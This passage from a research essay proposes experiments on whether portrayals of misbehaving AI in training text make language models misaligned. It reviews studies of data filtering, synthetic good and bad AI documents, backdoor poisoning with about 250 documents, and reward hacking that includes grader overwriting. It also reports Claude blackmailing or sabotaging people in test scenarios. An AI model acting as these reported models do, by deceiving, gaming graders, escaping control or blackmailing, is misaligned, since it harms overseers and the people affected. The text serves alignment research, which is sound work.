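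Nobody knows how many portrayals of AI got past the blocklist in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. They labelled 529 documents by hand, of which 230 depicted misaligned AIs or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They designed the blocklist to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. Since they built it around those documents, its success on them is weak evidence that it catches others. Most of the 529 came from AI safety sites or from web pages that contained science-fiction terms, which are the easiest to find with keywords. A story about a lighthouse that locks its keeper in would have stayed in the corpus if it used no word on the list.

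Checking for negative portrayals that the filter missed requires a random sample of the documents it kept. If 1 in 10,000 of those is a negative portrayal, a person who reads 10,000 will find about one. A language model would have to read about a million to find 100. That is roughly a billion tokens, and Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate that many synthetic tokens, so the check is affordable.

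A filter that catches more of the target text usually removes more harmless text as well. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that reached 98% recall at only 44% precision, so more than half of what it removed was harmless, and it removed over 8% of the training data. Tice and colleagues also prioritize recall over precision, and they say their keyword approach probably wouldn't suit commercial training. In an experiment, low precision is a problem because the filter removes text unrelated to the hypothesis. It would help to have a language model read the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the corpus. At $500 per billion tokens, reading all 46.5 billion flagged tokens would cost about $23,000, less than the roughly $35,000 that Tice and colleagues estimate for training one model.

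The filter also has to cover each later training stage whose effect the experimenters want to exclude. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the fifth of a corpus that scored highest for medical content. A model of about a billion parameters trained on the rest needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Their filter left in biology that overlaps with medicine, so ideas about AI may be harder to relearn. Still, a few stray documents in midtraining could undo part of the removal, so Tice and colleagues were right to filter that stage too.

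### The arms that are missing

Tice and colleagues removed all the portrayals of AI at once, so their result does not show which ones mattered. Further experimental arms could remove different kinds of portrayal separately.

The most important filtered model is trained without negative portrayals of AI but with all other writing about AI. Comparing it with the unfiltered model isolates the harm done by depictions of AIs behaving badly, because both models are trained on text about what AI assistants are, how they work and what people use them for. A list of words can't identify negative portrayals, because a novel in which a robot refuses to kill can contain the same words as one in which it agrees, so the classifier has to judge what the AI in each document does.

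Removing only the positive portrayals would test whether the good examples already on the web reduce misbehaviour. The AI Futures Project writes that there are thousands of stories about good AIs and thousands about bad ones, but Tice and colleagues describe natural text about aligned AI as rare. If it is rare, this arm would remove very little text, and a small effect would be weak evidence about what more good portrayals could do.

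The control arm described earlier, which loses the same amount of text at random, would show the side effects of filtering, such as training on 46.5 billion tokens of repeated text. The blocklist mostly caught writing on science, software, ecology, and military or government matters, so a better control would lose documents on those subjects that do not mention AI. Otherwise, a model might change because it trained on fewer essays about military ethics.

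Instead of removing negative portrayals, a language model could rewrite them to change what the AI does, so that the ship's computer opens the door when the crew asks, and keep the setting, characters and length the same. This separates the effect of the AI's conduct from the effect of AI appearing in the text at all, and the trained model loses no vocabulary or background knowledge. But machine-written prose has a recognisable style, so the experiment also needs an arm in which the same language model paraphrases the documents without changing the events. Rewriting 5 billion tokens would cost about $2,500 at the price Tice and colleagues paid.

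The last arm keeps factual discussion of misalignment and removes depictions of misaligned AIs. For example, it keeps an article explaining what deceptive alignment is and why researchers fear it, but removes stories, transcripts and news reports in which an AI deceives someone. This separates the two mechanisms described at the start, because out-of-context learning could work from the article alone, whereas learning a persona should depend much more on examples of an AI speaking and acting. Developers also need to know which of the two kinds of text to worry about.

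Many research papers contain both an explanation in the introduction and transcripts of a scheming model in the appendix, so this arm has to cut passages instead of whole documents. This is possible, since Glarou and Jaggi used a similar method as one of their baselines, replacing medical words with a blank marker that the model does not learn to predict.

With the paraphrase control, this makes six new arms and eight in total. Each new comparison is meant to detect only part of the 14-point gap, so it needs more runs than the original. To detect a 7-point effect with a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the formula gives 6 runs per arm, or 48 runs in total, at about $1.7 million. A team with less money should start with negative-only removal and the matched control, because these two test most directly whether negative portrayals cause the harm.

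### Does a model need to read about bad AIs?

Some researchers object that removing this text could make models less safe, because it contains most of what a model can learn about which AI actions people consider wrong. The usual example is reward hacking, which a model that has never read about it will probably try less often early in RL. But if the model does stumble on a trick that earns reward, it has less background for recognising the trick as cheating and correcting itself, so training on that success may do more damage. Filtering could also remove a warning sign. When a current model picks up a bad habit, it sometimes starts acting like a cartoon villain, and people notice. A model that had never read about such villains might go wrong less conspicuously.

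Tice and colleagues largely agree, at least about filtering as a policy. They cite research in which models that saw toxic text in pretraining learned to represent it and ended up safer. In their experiment, the synthetic documents that lowered misalignment often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. The filtered model's training data contained almost no such examples. They suggest that developers add examples of AI behaving well, put existing discussions of misalignment in context, and filter selectively. One candidate for removal is detailed writing on how researchers monitor a model's reasoning, because it could help a model detect monitoring. They also judge that once the data includes examples of good behavior, the benefits of large-scale filtering don't justify its complexity and the loss of useful data.

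This reply is about what companies should do. The objection matters less for an experiment, because nobody has to deploy the filtered model, but it does affect which tests to run. If ignorance makes a model worse at correcting itself during RL, a filtered model could look better as a base model and worse after post-training, and the natural effect would change sign. The rewriting arm is useful here too, because the model would still read about AI in the same settings, but without the examples of bad conduct.

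### A remedy does not identify a cause

Tice and colleagues got their largest improvement by adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs to the ordinary corpus, which reduced misaligned choices on the first question set from 45% to 9%. Filtering reduced them only to 31%. Anthropic has also experimented with stories about AIs that behave well. Such results don't establish that stories about badly behaved AIs caused the misbehaviour.

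If documents about well-behaved AIs improved a model's behavior, this would not show that portrayals of AI caused its bad habits. The documents give the model examples of what to do, which could help whether those habits came from stories about robots, human villains in thrillers, or carelessly designed rewards.

The same experiment provides direct evidence for this. When Tice and colleagues also added the good documents to the filtered corpus, misaligned choices fell from 31% to 4%. The good documents helped this much even though the filter had already removed nearly all the negative portrayals it could find, leaving few for them to counteract.

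OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, further weakens the inference. It describes an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. One version trained on synthetic documents about good AIs, one on documents about bad AIs, and one on neither. After reasoning training, both versions with extra documents scored as well as or better than the third on all seven chat tests. If an improvement after adding good stories showed that bad stories were the cause, then an improvement after adding bad stories would show that the model had seen too few of them. OpenAI suggests, more plausibly, that either kind of document makes alignment more salient to the model.

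Bad portrayals still appear to matter, although adding good documents worked much better than filtering. Removing AI text cut misaligned choices by a third when nothing else changed. When good documents were present throughout training, filtering lowered the rate from 9% to 4%. Tice and colleagues call gains of this size marginal, but those 5 points are more than half of the misbehaviour that was left. Filtering did not help when they added the good documents only at the very end of base-model training, where the rate was 1% without filtering and 3% with it.

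These combined results are the most useful ones for a developer choosing how to train the next model, because they show what each measure adds to the other. They can't settle claim (b), because testing it requires comparing the ordinary corpus with the filtered one, with no synthetic documents in either.

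## Adding portrayals in realistic amounts and realistic form

An ablation compares two doses of portrayals, the natural one and one close to zero. Adding portrayals lets researchers measure how behaviour changes over a range of doses, which would help them interpret the 14-point gap after filtering. The existing arms cover only a few doses, and their text is very unlike typical web text.

### The synthetic-document arms

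Tice and colleagues trained two more models on the ordinary corpus plus machine-written documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the tokens (5 billion in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining). In one model's documents the AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The team also trained versions that received only 500 million tokens of documents. Some of these models read them spread through midtraining. Others read them in an extra final stage of 1 billion tokens, half documents and half ordinary text. The base models then chose the misaligned option at these rates:

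| Documents added | Tokens of documents | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45% | 40% |
| Bad, throughout training | 5.5 billion | 51% | 40% |
| Bad, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 60% |
| Bad, final stage only | 0.5 billion | 74% | 68% |
| Good, throughout training | 5.5 billion | 9% | 6% |
| Good, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 4% |
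| Good, final stage only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 1% |

Good documents had a large effect no matter when in training the models read them. Bad documents spread through all of training had little effect on the matching questions and none on the textbook questions. But bad portrayals can affect behaviour beyond the scenarios they describe. In the late arms, a tenth as much bad text, added during midtraining, raised the rate on the textbook questions by 20 points.

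The results from the two sets of bad arms are also hard to reconcile. The model with bad documents throughout training trained on the same 500 million tokens in midtraining as the midtraining-only model, plus another 5 billion before that, yet its misalignment rate finished 16 points lower. The rate dropped sharply early in midtraining, even though the proportion of bad documents was the same as before. Tice and colleagues call this unexpected and see no obvious fault in their setup that would explain it. Chance may have contributed, since each arm was run only once. Whatever the reason, the timing of a portrayal mattered at least as much as the amount, so a dose experiment has to hold timing fixed.

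### How the documents differ from real exposure

To generate the documents, Tice and colleagues gave language models a test question, the action the AI takes, the action it rejects and a list of topics. They told the models to write a particular kind of text, such as a research paper, news article, lecture transcript or film plot summary, to explain why the AI chose as it did, and not to repeat the answer options word for word. This produced nearly 15 million documents of about 740 tokens each.

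Each question had about 2,780 bad documents and 2,815 good ones. A model in the bad arm therefore read about 2 million tokens, roughly the length of twenty novels, in which an AI faced the same choice and always made the same decision. Real portrayals are repetitive too (thousands of pages mention HAL 9000), but they disagree about what AIs are like and seldom repeatedly show one narrow decision.

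The style is also unusually uniform. One of the bad documents opens with a statement that the chapter examines a highly capable AI that must choose between two ways of designing its successor, followed by the AI's choice. In a novel, the reader often has to work out why a machine acts as it does, and most of the words are about other characters and places. Real documents also come with replies, jokes and reviews that call the plot silly.

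Finally, the documents describe the same situations as the test. A model that has read 2,780 accounts of an AI secretly making its successor loyal to itself is close to recalling an answer when asked what an AI designing its successor would do.

### How much of the effect is closeness?

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger raised this point about an early release of the results. In a side experiment, the team had added fiction about good AIs during midtraining, which worked much less well than the synthetic documents. One set was about 880 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other was 29,000 stories in which a newly invented token stood for a virtuous character. Roger was surprised that the fiction did not do better, and guessed that much of the main effect arose because the synthetic documents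 closely resembled the test questions.

The team replied that the stories were probably too thin. They read more like novels than blog posts and contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the character should behave. In the published paper, Tice and colleagues give both explanations and say closeness may be the main one.

Both explanations fit the data, but a small experiment could distinguish them by comparing short, dense documents about situations unlike any test question with long stories about the test's own situations. The results would support the team's reply if the dense documents work better, and Roger's explanation if the stories do.

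Good documents cut misaligned choices on the textbook questions from 40% to 6% without covering their scenarios, but this is weaker evidence against Roger than it seems, because the questions only test whether a lesson carries over to a slightly different scenario. Claude wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about many of the same dangers. In a question from one set, the AI finds a way to copy its own weights out of the developer's control. In a question from the other, it finds a path through several layers of safety defences. The aligned answer to both is to report the problem.

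OpenAI trained its larger model on the same documents and included tests that resembled the documents less. After reasoning training, models trained on good documents and those trained on bad ones still differed clearly on the matching questions and less on the textbook questions. They did not differ consistently on the chat and agentic tests. The reasoning training may account for part of this, but the pattern fits Roger's guess.

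Another experiment suggests that text showing conduct affects models more than text that only describes it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, midtrained models on a fictional seven-rule charter for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned them on examples covering five of the rules. In their largest model, midtraining on the charter raised compliance with the other two rules to 53%, compared with 19% for a control. When the researchers replaced the midtraining documents that showed those two rules in action with the same number of tokens of general description, the gain shrank, both in this model and in a smaller one. Much of what people write online about AI is argument and prediction, so it may have less effect per token than documents in which an AI makes a choice.

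### The natural dose is unknown

To choose realistic doses, researchers need to know how much of an ordinary web corpus portrays AI, and how much of that is negative. Nobody seems to have measured either. Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, but this is only a loose upper limit on the share that portrays AI, because the blocklist also caught much other text.

The closest thing to a direct count of AI portrayals covers only how AIs describe themselves. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, searched two pretraining corpora and two post-training mixtures for stock AI self-descriptions, such as denials of being conscious. These phrases were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the post-training conversations. Ordinary corpora therefore seem to contain little first-person AI speech, but the search didn't measure how often people write about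 AIs, or how favorably.

The measurement would be cheap. If 1 document in 2,000 is a negative portrayal, a random sample of 800,000 documents contains about 400 of them, enough to estimate the share to within about 10%. At 1,000 tokens per document, a language model would have to read 800 million tokens, which would cost about $400 at the price Tice and colleagues paid for generating text. Deciding what to count is harder. A news report about a biased hiring algorithm and a film in which a computer murders the crew are both negative, but a useful measurement would count them separately.

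### A straight line does not fit

Suppose, only to illustrate the arithmetic, that negative portrayals make up 0.05% of the corpus, or 250 million of its 500 billion tokens. The 5 billion tokens of bad documents in the pretraining corpus would then be 20 times the natural amount. They raised misaligned choices by 6 points, so if every token counts equally, the natural amount would account for 6/20, or 0.3 points. Yet filtering lowered the rate by 14 points, more than 40 times as much.

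Changing the assumption does not easily make the straight line fit. For the natural dose to account for 14 points, negative portrayals would have to make up 2.3% of the corpus. That is a quarter of everything the blocklist caught, which seems far too much for a filter whose most frequent triggers were terms like "machine learning". The synthetic documents should also have a larger effect per token than real ones because they match the test, which makes the mismatch worse.

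One explanation is saturation, meaning the natural dose already causes most of the harm such text can cause. Another is that the filter removed something else that raised the rate. The 6-point figure may also be misleading. In the model that received bad documents only in midtraining, the rate rose by 22 points from 500 million tokens, about twice the assumed natural dose. Scaling that linearly gives about 11 points for the natural dose, close to the filtering result. Late text probably has more effect than text spread through training, because less ordinary text follows it, so this agreement may be a coincidence.

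A dose curve could tell saturation apart from an effect of something else in the filtered text. A simple saturating curve is

rate(d) = 31 + M × d/(d + h)

where d is the dose in multiples of the natural one, M is the largest rise that portrayals can cause, and h is the dose that produces half of it. The 31 is the filtered model's rate. Fitting the curve to 45% at the natural dose and 51% at 21 times natural (the original text plus 20 times as much again) gives M ≈ 20 points and h ≈ 0.46. The rival account is a straight line through the same two points, with the filter's effect coming from something other than negative portrayals. They predict:

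| Dose of negative portrayals | Tokens in a 500-billion-token corpus | Straight line | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 44.7% | 31.0% |
| A quarter of natural | 62.5 million | 44.8% | 38.2% |
| Natural | 250 million | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 times natural | 1 billion | 45.9% | 49.3% |
| 16 times natural | 4 billion | 49.5% | 50.9% |

The two accounts' predictions differ by almost 14 points at zero dose and by less than 2 points at 16 times the natural dose. Adding large amounts of negative portrayals, as most experiments do because it is easy, is therefore a poor way to find out what the natural dose does. The informative doses are below the natural one, and testing them requires a filter that removes negative portrayals and little else.

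Saturation would also help explain why good documents did so much more than bad ones. If the web already has plenty of villainous AIs and few good ones, a model learns more from an extra good document than from an extra bad one, which mostly repeats what it has already seen. Saturation also fits the finding that the base models reached their final misalignment rates early in midtraining, which Tice and colleagues take as some evidence that much less data would have given similar results. But the late bad documents pushed the rate to 74%, so 51% is at most a ceiling on what evenly spread text can do, not on the test itself.

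### A design with realistic doses

The added portrayals should be real web documents. Researchers would run a classifier over a large web crawl, collect negative portrayals with their original length, style and mixture of genres, and substitute them for random ordinary text in the corpus. They would spread these documents through pretraining and midtraining in the same way as the naturally occurring ones. Each smaller dose should be a subset of the next larger one, so that arms differ in the amount of portrayals and not in which stories they contain.

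The supply of real documents limits how high the dose can go. At the assumed natural share, raising the dose to 4 times natural takes another 750 million tokens of negative portrayals, which means searching 1.5 trillion tokens of web text. Reaching 16 times natural means searching 7.5 trillion tokens, more than the whole pretraining corpus of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Beyond that, the experimenters would have to repeat documents, and repetition is part of what made the synthetic arms unrealistic. The 16-times arm is still worth running once because its dose is close to that of the synthetic documents, so any difference in results would show what the machine-written, test-matched form adds.

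The saturating curve predicts a gap of about 7 points between a quarter of the natural dose and the full dose. Detecting that gap takes 6 runs per arm, as with the filtering arms. Five doses therefore take 30 runs, or a little over $1 million at Tice and colleagues' estimated cost per model. Researchers with less money should drop the highest dose first.

### Text on the same subject without the slant

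Adding bad documents gives the model more text in which AIs behave badly, but also more text about AI in general. OpenAI's finding that good and bad documents often helped equally on chat tests suggests that the amount of text about AI can matter a good deal. To separate the two effects, the experiment needs an arm with neutral text on the same topics, such as descriptions of AIs doing routine work that raises no question of good or bad conduct.

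The effect of slant is then the difference between the bad arm and the neutral arm, and the effect of subject matter is the difference between the neutral arm and the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues' good and bad documents came from the same scenarios and differed mainly in what the AI did, so the gap between 9% and 51% is good evidence that slant matters. But without a neutral arm, it is hard to tell whether good portrayals have a larger effect than bad ones. Compared with the ordinary corpus's 45%, good documents lowered the rate by 36 points and bad documents raised it by only 6. If neutral documents about the same scenarios would have lowered the rate to 30%, the good and bad documents would each have moved it 21 points from neutral, and the asymmetry would come only from using the ordinary corpus as the baseline.

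Baines and colleagues ran experiments with 1 million to 1 billion midtraining tokens. Their control arm used unrelated documents, which controls for the amount of extra training but not for the effect of the subject. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect whether language models trust and cooperate, is a closer model for the neutral arm. The study turned each scenario into four versions of a document, one for each of four imagined worlds. It generated 13,440 sets of four, discarded sets that failed quality checks, and trimmed the rest until the four corpora were nearly equal in length, at about 11 million words each.

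Real web documents don't come in such pairs, but researchers could match each negative portrayal with a neutral document of similar length, date and genre. For example, they could match a review of a film about a murderous robot with a review of a film about a harmless one. Genre matters because a neutral arm full of software manuals would differ from the negative arm in far more than how it portrays AI.

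### Tests by people who have not seen the documents

Real documents are not generated from the test questions, so training on them avoids the worst form of similarity between training text and test questions. A milder form remains, because the ordinary corpus contains AI safety writing like the writing that Tice and colleagues' questions came from.

One group should therefore write the tests from a bare list of behaviours, such as deceiving a supervisor or quietly disabling a safeguard, without seeing the documents or the classifier's instructions. They should set most of the situations in ordinary work, with no mention of oversight or alignment. Once the tests are final, another group can measure how similar each item is to its nearest training documents. Plotting the effect against this similarity shows how quickly the effect fades as items become less like the documents. If Roger's suggestion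 is right, it should fade quickly.

### Documents or share of the corpus

So far the dose has been a share of the corpus, but the effect may depend on the number of documents instead, because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that about 250 planted documents can create a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The researchers trained 72 models, with three seeds for each combination of model size, amount of clean text and number of planted documents. Each planted document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

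A larger corpus drawn from the same web contains more AI portrayals at the same share, so it matters whether their effect depends on their count or their share. If it depends on the count, a model trained on 5 trillion tokens gets ten times the effective dose of one trained on 500 billion. If it depends on the share, both get the same dose. Experimenters can test this by putting 250 million tokens of portrayals into a corpus of 500 billion tokens and into one of 125 billion. Similar effects would favour the count. If 62.5 million tokens in the smaller corpus match the effect of 250 million in the larger one, the share is the better measure. Each corpus size needs its own arm without negative portrayals, because a model trained on less text is also less capable.

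There are good reasons to doubt that the poisoning result carries over to portrayals of AI. One is that portrayals compete with other writing about AI, while a planted trigger has no such competition. A model trained on many documents about helpful software for each one about a murderous computer should learn something like the average, which depends on the share of each kind of document.

The planted documents also changed the models' writing only when the trigger was present, which is what an attacker wants. The worry about portrayals is that they have a broader effect, changing how a model acts in situations none of them mention, and the attack did not do this.

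Even for backdoors, the number of poisoned examples needed is not always constant. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), a 7-billion-parameter model fully learned the hidden behaviour when 3% of the examples were poisoned, while models of 13 and 30 billion parameters needed at least 5% and 10% respectively. The pretraining study also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. That fits the results of Tice and colleagues, where bad documents had the most effect when little or no ordinary training followed them.

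The number of documents, rather than their share of the training data, may be the right measure for portrayals that behave like triggers. A fictional AI with a distinctive name or plot appears in few other documents, so a couple of hundred pages about it might be enough for a model to reproduce its behaviour when a prompt resembles the story. This may be what happened when Claude took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's own papers. A dose experiment should therefore report both the number of documents and their share, and include some tests that closely resemble one well-known story.

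### A drop in the ocean

The AI Futures Project's remark that its own writing is a drop in the ocean is a claim about the slope of the dose curve at the natural dose. The remark is right for nearly every author, whether the curve is straight or saturating. An essay of 50,000 tokens that appears once in the corpus raises the misalignment rate by 0.00006 points on the straight line and by about 0.0009 points on the saturating curve, which is steeper at that dose. If a thousand sites copy the whole essay, the increase is 0.06 points on the line and about 0.8 on the curve.

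If whole communities of authors stopped writing negative portrayals and half of all such portrayals disappeared from the web, the rate would fall by about 0.15 points on the straight line and by a little over 3 points on the saturating curve. Removing all of them would lower the rate by 14 points on the saturating curve, so most of the benefit comes from removing the second half. This favours filtering by developers, who can remove nearly everything, over asking people to write less, which would leave plenty of text behind.

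The remark is weakest for text that works like a trigger. One famous scenario can easily appear in more than 250 documents, counting copies, summaries and discussions. If what matters for rare and distinctive stories is the number of documents, a single author could teach models how one particular AI behaves without measurably changing how the models behave in general.

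## Carrying the comparison through full post-training

Most of the misalignment rates given so far come from base models, which companies do not offer as assistants. Claim (b) is about finished models, so every arm has to go through the post-training of a commercial model before the comparison. The AI Futures Project expects post-training to remove most of the difference between arms, while Anthropic expects the difference to survive in situations that post-training did not cover. A persistence test can show which happens for a given behaviour.

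### The retained gap

The experimenters take the base models from every arm and give them identical post-training, with the same example conversations in the same order, the same preference pairs, the same RL tasks and the same grader. RL can't be identical word for word, because each model learns from its own attempts, but the tasks and the scoring can be. The experimenters save a copy of each model at fixed points and run the same tests, with the same prompts, on every copy. For two arms A and B, the retained gap after t steps is

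R(t) = (Y_A(t) − Y_B(t)) / (Y_A(0) − Y_B(0))

where Y is again the misalignment rate. A value of 1 means that the whole difference survived and 0 means that it disappeared. A negative value means that the arms changed places. In the earlier example, where post-training lowered rates of 40% and 30% to 8% and 6%, R is 0.2.

R tracks the gap in points, so it can fall while the relative difference stays the same, as in that example. Experimenters should report the rates alongside R and omit R when the starting gap is small, because dividing by a number near zero greatly amplifies noise.

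Base models perform too poorly on agentic tests to show any gap between arms. For these tests, t = 0 has to come after a short stage of supervised fine-tuning that teaches every arm to follow instructions and use tools.

R also doesn't depend on whether the difference came from the text or from chance. If one model happened to come out of pretraining worse than another, post-training could preserve that difference just as well as one caused by the text. Putting two seeds of the same arm through the test would show how well chance differences persist.

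### After supervised and preference training

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning and preference training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then tested the models with several system prompts, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. When the system prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, the model that was given good documents throughout training chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

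Those figures are not a fair match for the base-model rates, because the base models got a prompt that only told them they were an AI. Asking a model to be harmless lowers the rate by itself, by more than 7 points in the ordinary model. The closest match among the system prompts is "You are an AI assistant", which gives these rates on the questions with matching documents:

| Arm | Before post-training | After | Gap to ordinary model, before | Gap after | R | R on textbook questions |
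|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 44.7% | 41.0% | | | | |
| Filtered corpus | 30.9% | 31.4% | −13.8 | −9.6 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Good documents, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | −35.5 | −28.6 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Good, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | −38.7 | −20.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Good, final stage only | 0.9% | 14.4% | −43.8 | −26.6 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Bad documents, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | +6.1 | −14.2 | −2.3 | starting gap too small |
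| Bad, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | +22.5 | +5.8 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Bad, final stage only | 73.5% | 47.5% | +28.8 | +6.5 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

About 70% of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models remained after full post-training. The gap shrank because the ordinary model improved by nearly 4 points while the filtered one did not change. As a share of the ordinary model's misbehaviour, the gap fell from 31% to 23%.

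The 0.70 is a rough estimate because each arm had one pretraining run and one post-training run. If post-training seeds contribute a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the value used for illustration earlier, the 95% interval for R runs from about 0.2 to 1.2, which is consistent with anything from a nearly complete loss to no loss. Allowing for random variation in pretraining would widen the interval further.

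Most of the other arms moved closer to the ordinary model. Models given good documents got worse by 3 to 14 points, and those given bad documents late in training improved by 20 to 26. Tice and colleagues attribute the first change to a mismatch between the good documents, which concerned deception and power-seeking, and the safety conversations in post-training, which mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or toxic material. If they are right, this was a mild test of persistence, because post-training did little to address the behaviour being tested.

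The model given bad documents throughout training began slightly worse than the ordinary model and finished 14 points better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier to train out later. This is plausible, but the safety conversations hardly dealt with the conduct in question, and models given bad documents late in training finished worse than the ordinary one. The model given them throughout had also behaved oddly in midtraining, so any explanation needs support from a second run.

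With no system prompt, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 35% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Adding "You are an AI assistant" raised the ordinary model's rate to 41% and left the filtered model's almost unchanged. On the textbook questions, the same sentence raised the ordinary model's rate from 29% to 39% and the filtered model's by only 1 point. The self-fulfilling hypothesis predicts this pattern, because a model that has read the web's portrayals of AI should behave worse when a prompt tells it that it is an AI.

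Other models trained on ordinary web text do not follow that pattern. Tice and colleagues ran the same questions on Llama 2, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 models of about 7 billion parameters, and all three behaved better when told that they were AI assistants. With that prompt, Olmo 3 chose the misaligned option only 14% of the time, about as rarely as the models trained on good documents. Its developers trained it on roughly ten times as much text and also used RL, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. Still, the result means that portrayals in ordinary web text can account for at most 14 points of Olmo 3's misbehaviour on this test.

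Tice and colleagues then trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, to see whether harmless extra training would bring back the base models' behavior. Misalignment rates mostly stayed at their post-training levels. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), by contrast, the advantage from documents promoting compassion for animals disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning. Persistence also varied by test in Tice's study, where post-training removed most of the differences between arms on the personality questions.

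### Which kinds of post-training remove the effect

An earlier Anthropic experiment compared several kinds of post-training. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set, of 92 million tokens, described a fictional world in which Claude never reward hacks. The other, of 150 million tokens, described a world in which it does so whenever it can. The team then trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, going through it three times.

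The largest model in their series reward hacked in 4.7% of test tasks before this training. The rate rose to 9.1% after the documents about a cheating Claude and fell to 3.5% after those about an honest one. For a model of Anthropic's small Haiku class, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the cheating documents and fell to 2.9% after the honest ones. One model in the series did not reward hack more after the cheating documents, which the team could not explain. The smallest did not reward hack less after the honest ones, probably because it struggled to stay on task.

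Hu and colleagues then post-trained copies of the Haiku model in different ways. The minimal treatment, RL that rewarded only the correct answer format, left the effects in place. In a programming test where the model could overwrite the function that graded its work, the model trained on the cheating documents tried to do so in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the baseline.

The results differed under more realistic post-training, which was either supervised fine-tuning on conversations or RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Every version reduced attempts to overwrite the grader to zero or within error of zero, and all but one removed the increase in deception. Milder effects sometimes survived. The honest documents still reduced reward hacking after RL but not after supervised fine-tuning. The team thinks supervised fine-tuning removes more of the documents' effects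 because it trains the model on answers written elsewhere, while RL works with answers the model itself produces. They tested the two methods separately and expect that a commercial pipeline, which uses both in sequence, would remove more.

The AI Futures Project relies on this study for its view that post-training removes most of the effect. It also points out that Hu and colleagues added their documents in a concentrated block, which makes them far more prominent than stories scattered through a pretraining corpus. Both points are fair, but the project concedes in a footnote that concentrated documents might also be easier to train away. If so, their quick removal is weaker evidence about stories spread through pretraining. Tice's results give this some support, since good documents spread throughout training kept 81% of their effect, while those added late kept 54% to 61%.

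Hu and colleagues also found that an effect can come back. After training on the documents and supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness, all of their models rarely reasoned about how to maximise reward. They then trained these models with RL in an environment whose grader accepted both cheating and honest solutions. All the models learned to cheat more, but those trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward far more often than the others. A retained gap near zero at the end of safety training may therefore grow during later RL.

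### RL on mathematics and code

Neither study used the long RL on mathematics and programming that is now common at leading labs. In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI included it in the experiment mentioned earlier, which used a model about the size of o4-mini. One version of the model trained on 230,000 of Tice's good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones (about 340 million tokens each), and a third on none. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions with answers that a program can check.

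OpenAI left out safety training because safety training could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The three models scored similarly on tests of science and competitive programming, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain any difference in behavior.

On Tice's questions, the model trained on good documents still behaved better after RL than the model trained on bad ones, and the model trained on neither came in between. The gaps were smaller than in Tice's experiment, and all three models chose the aligned option much more often.

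The seven chat tests resembled the documents less. They included prompts that check whether a model follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw out deception, and an adapted version of the blackmail scenario. The models trained on good and bad documents scored similarly on five tests. The model trained on good documents did better on the blackmail test, and the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of sustained concern for human well-being. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during RL, even though none of the RL was about safety.

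The agentic tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The model trained on good documents did best on tests for colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking a long document. The three models' average results across the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

OpenAI presents these as early negative results. They are good evidence that this kind of document has no large, general effect on the behavior of a model trained this way. They are weaker evidence that the effect is zero, because OpenAI describes only one run for each condition. They also can't show how portrayals of AI in ordinary web text affect a model, since all three models were pretrained on the same web text.

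### RL on harmlessness

Two months later, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported an effect that did last. They first asked why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed or sabotaged people in test scenarios. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 played an AI that could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved at a high rate when the scenario called it "Claude", and much more often when the researchers replaced that name with others chosen at random.

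Anthropic takes this as support for its view that the model falls back on its pretraining when it steps outside the safety-trained character called Claude. The result resembles the rise in Tice's ordinary model when a prompt called it an AI assistant. The name test does not show which texts the fallback behaviour came from. Giving the character a human name and job would help identify them, because a similar rise would point to thrillers in general rather than stories about AI.

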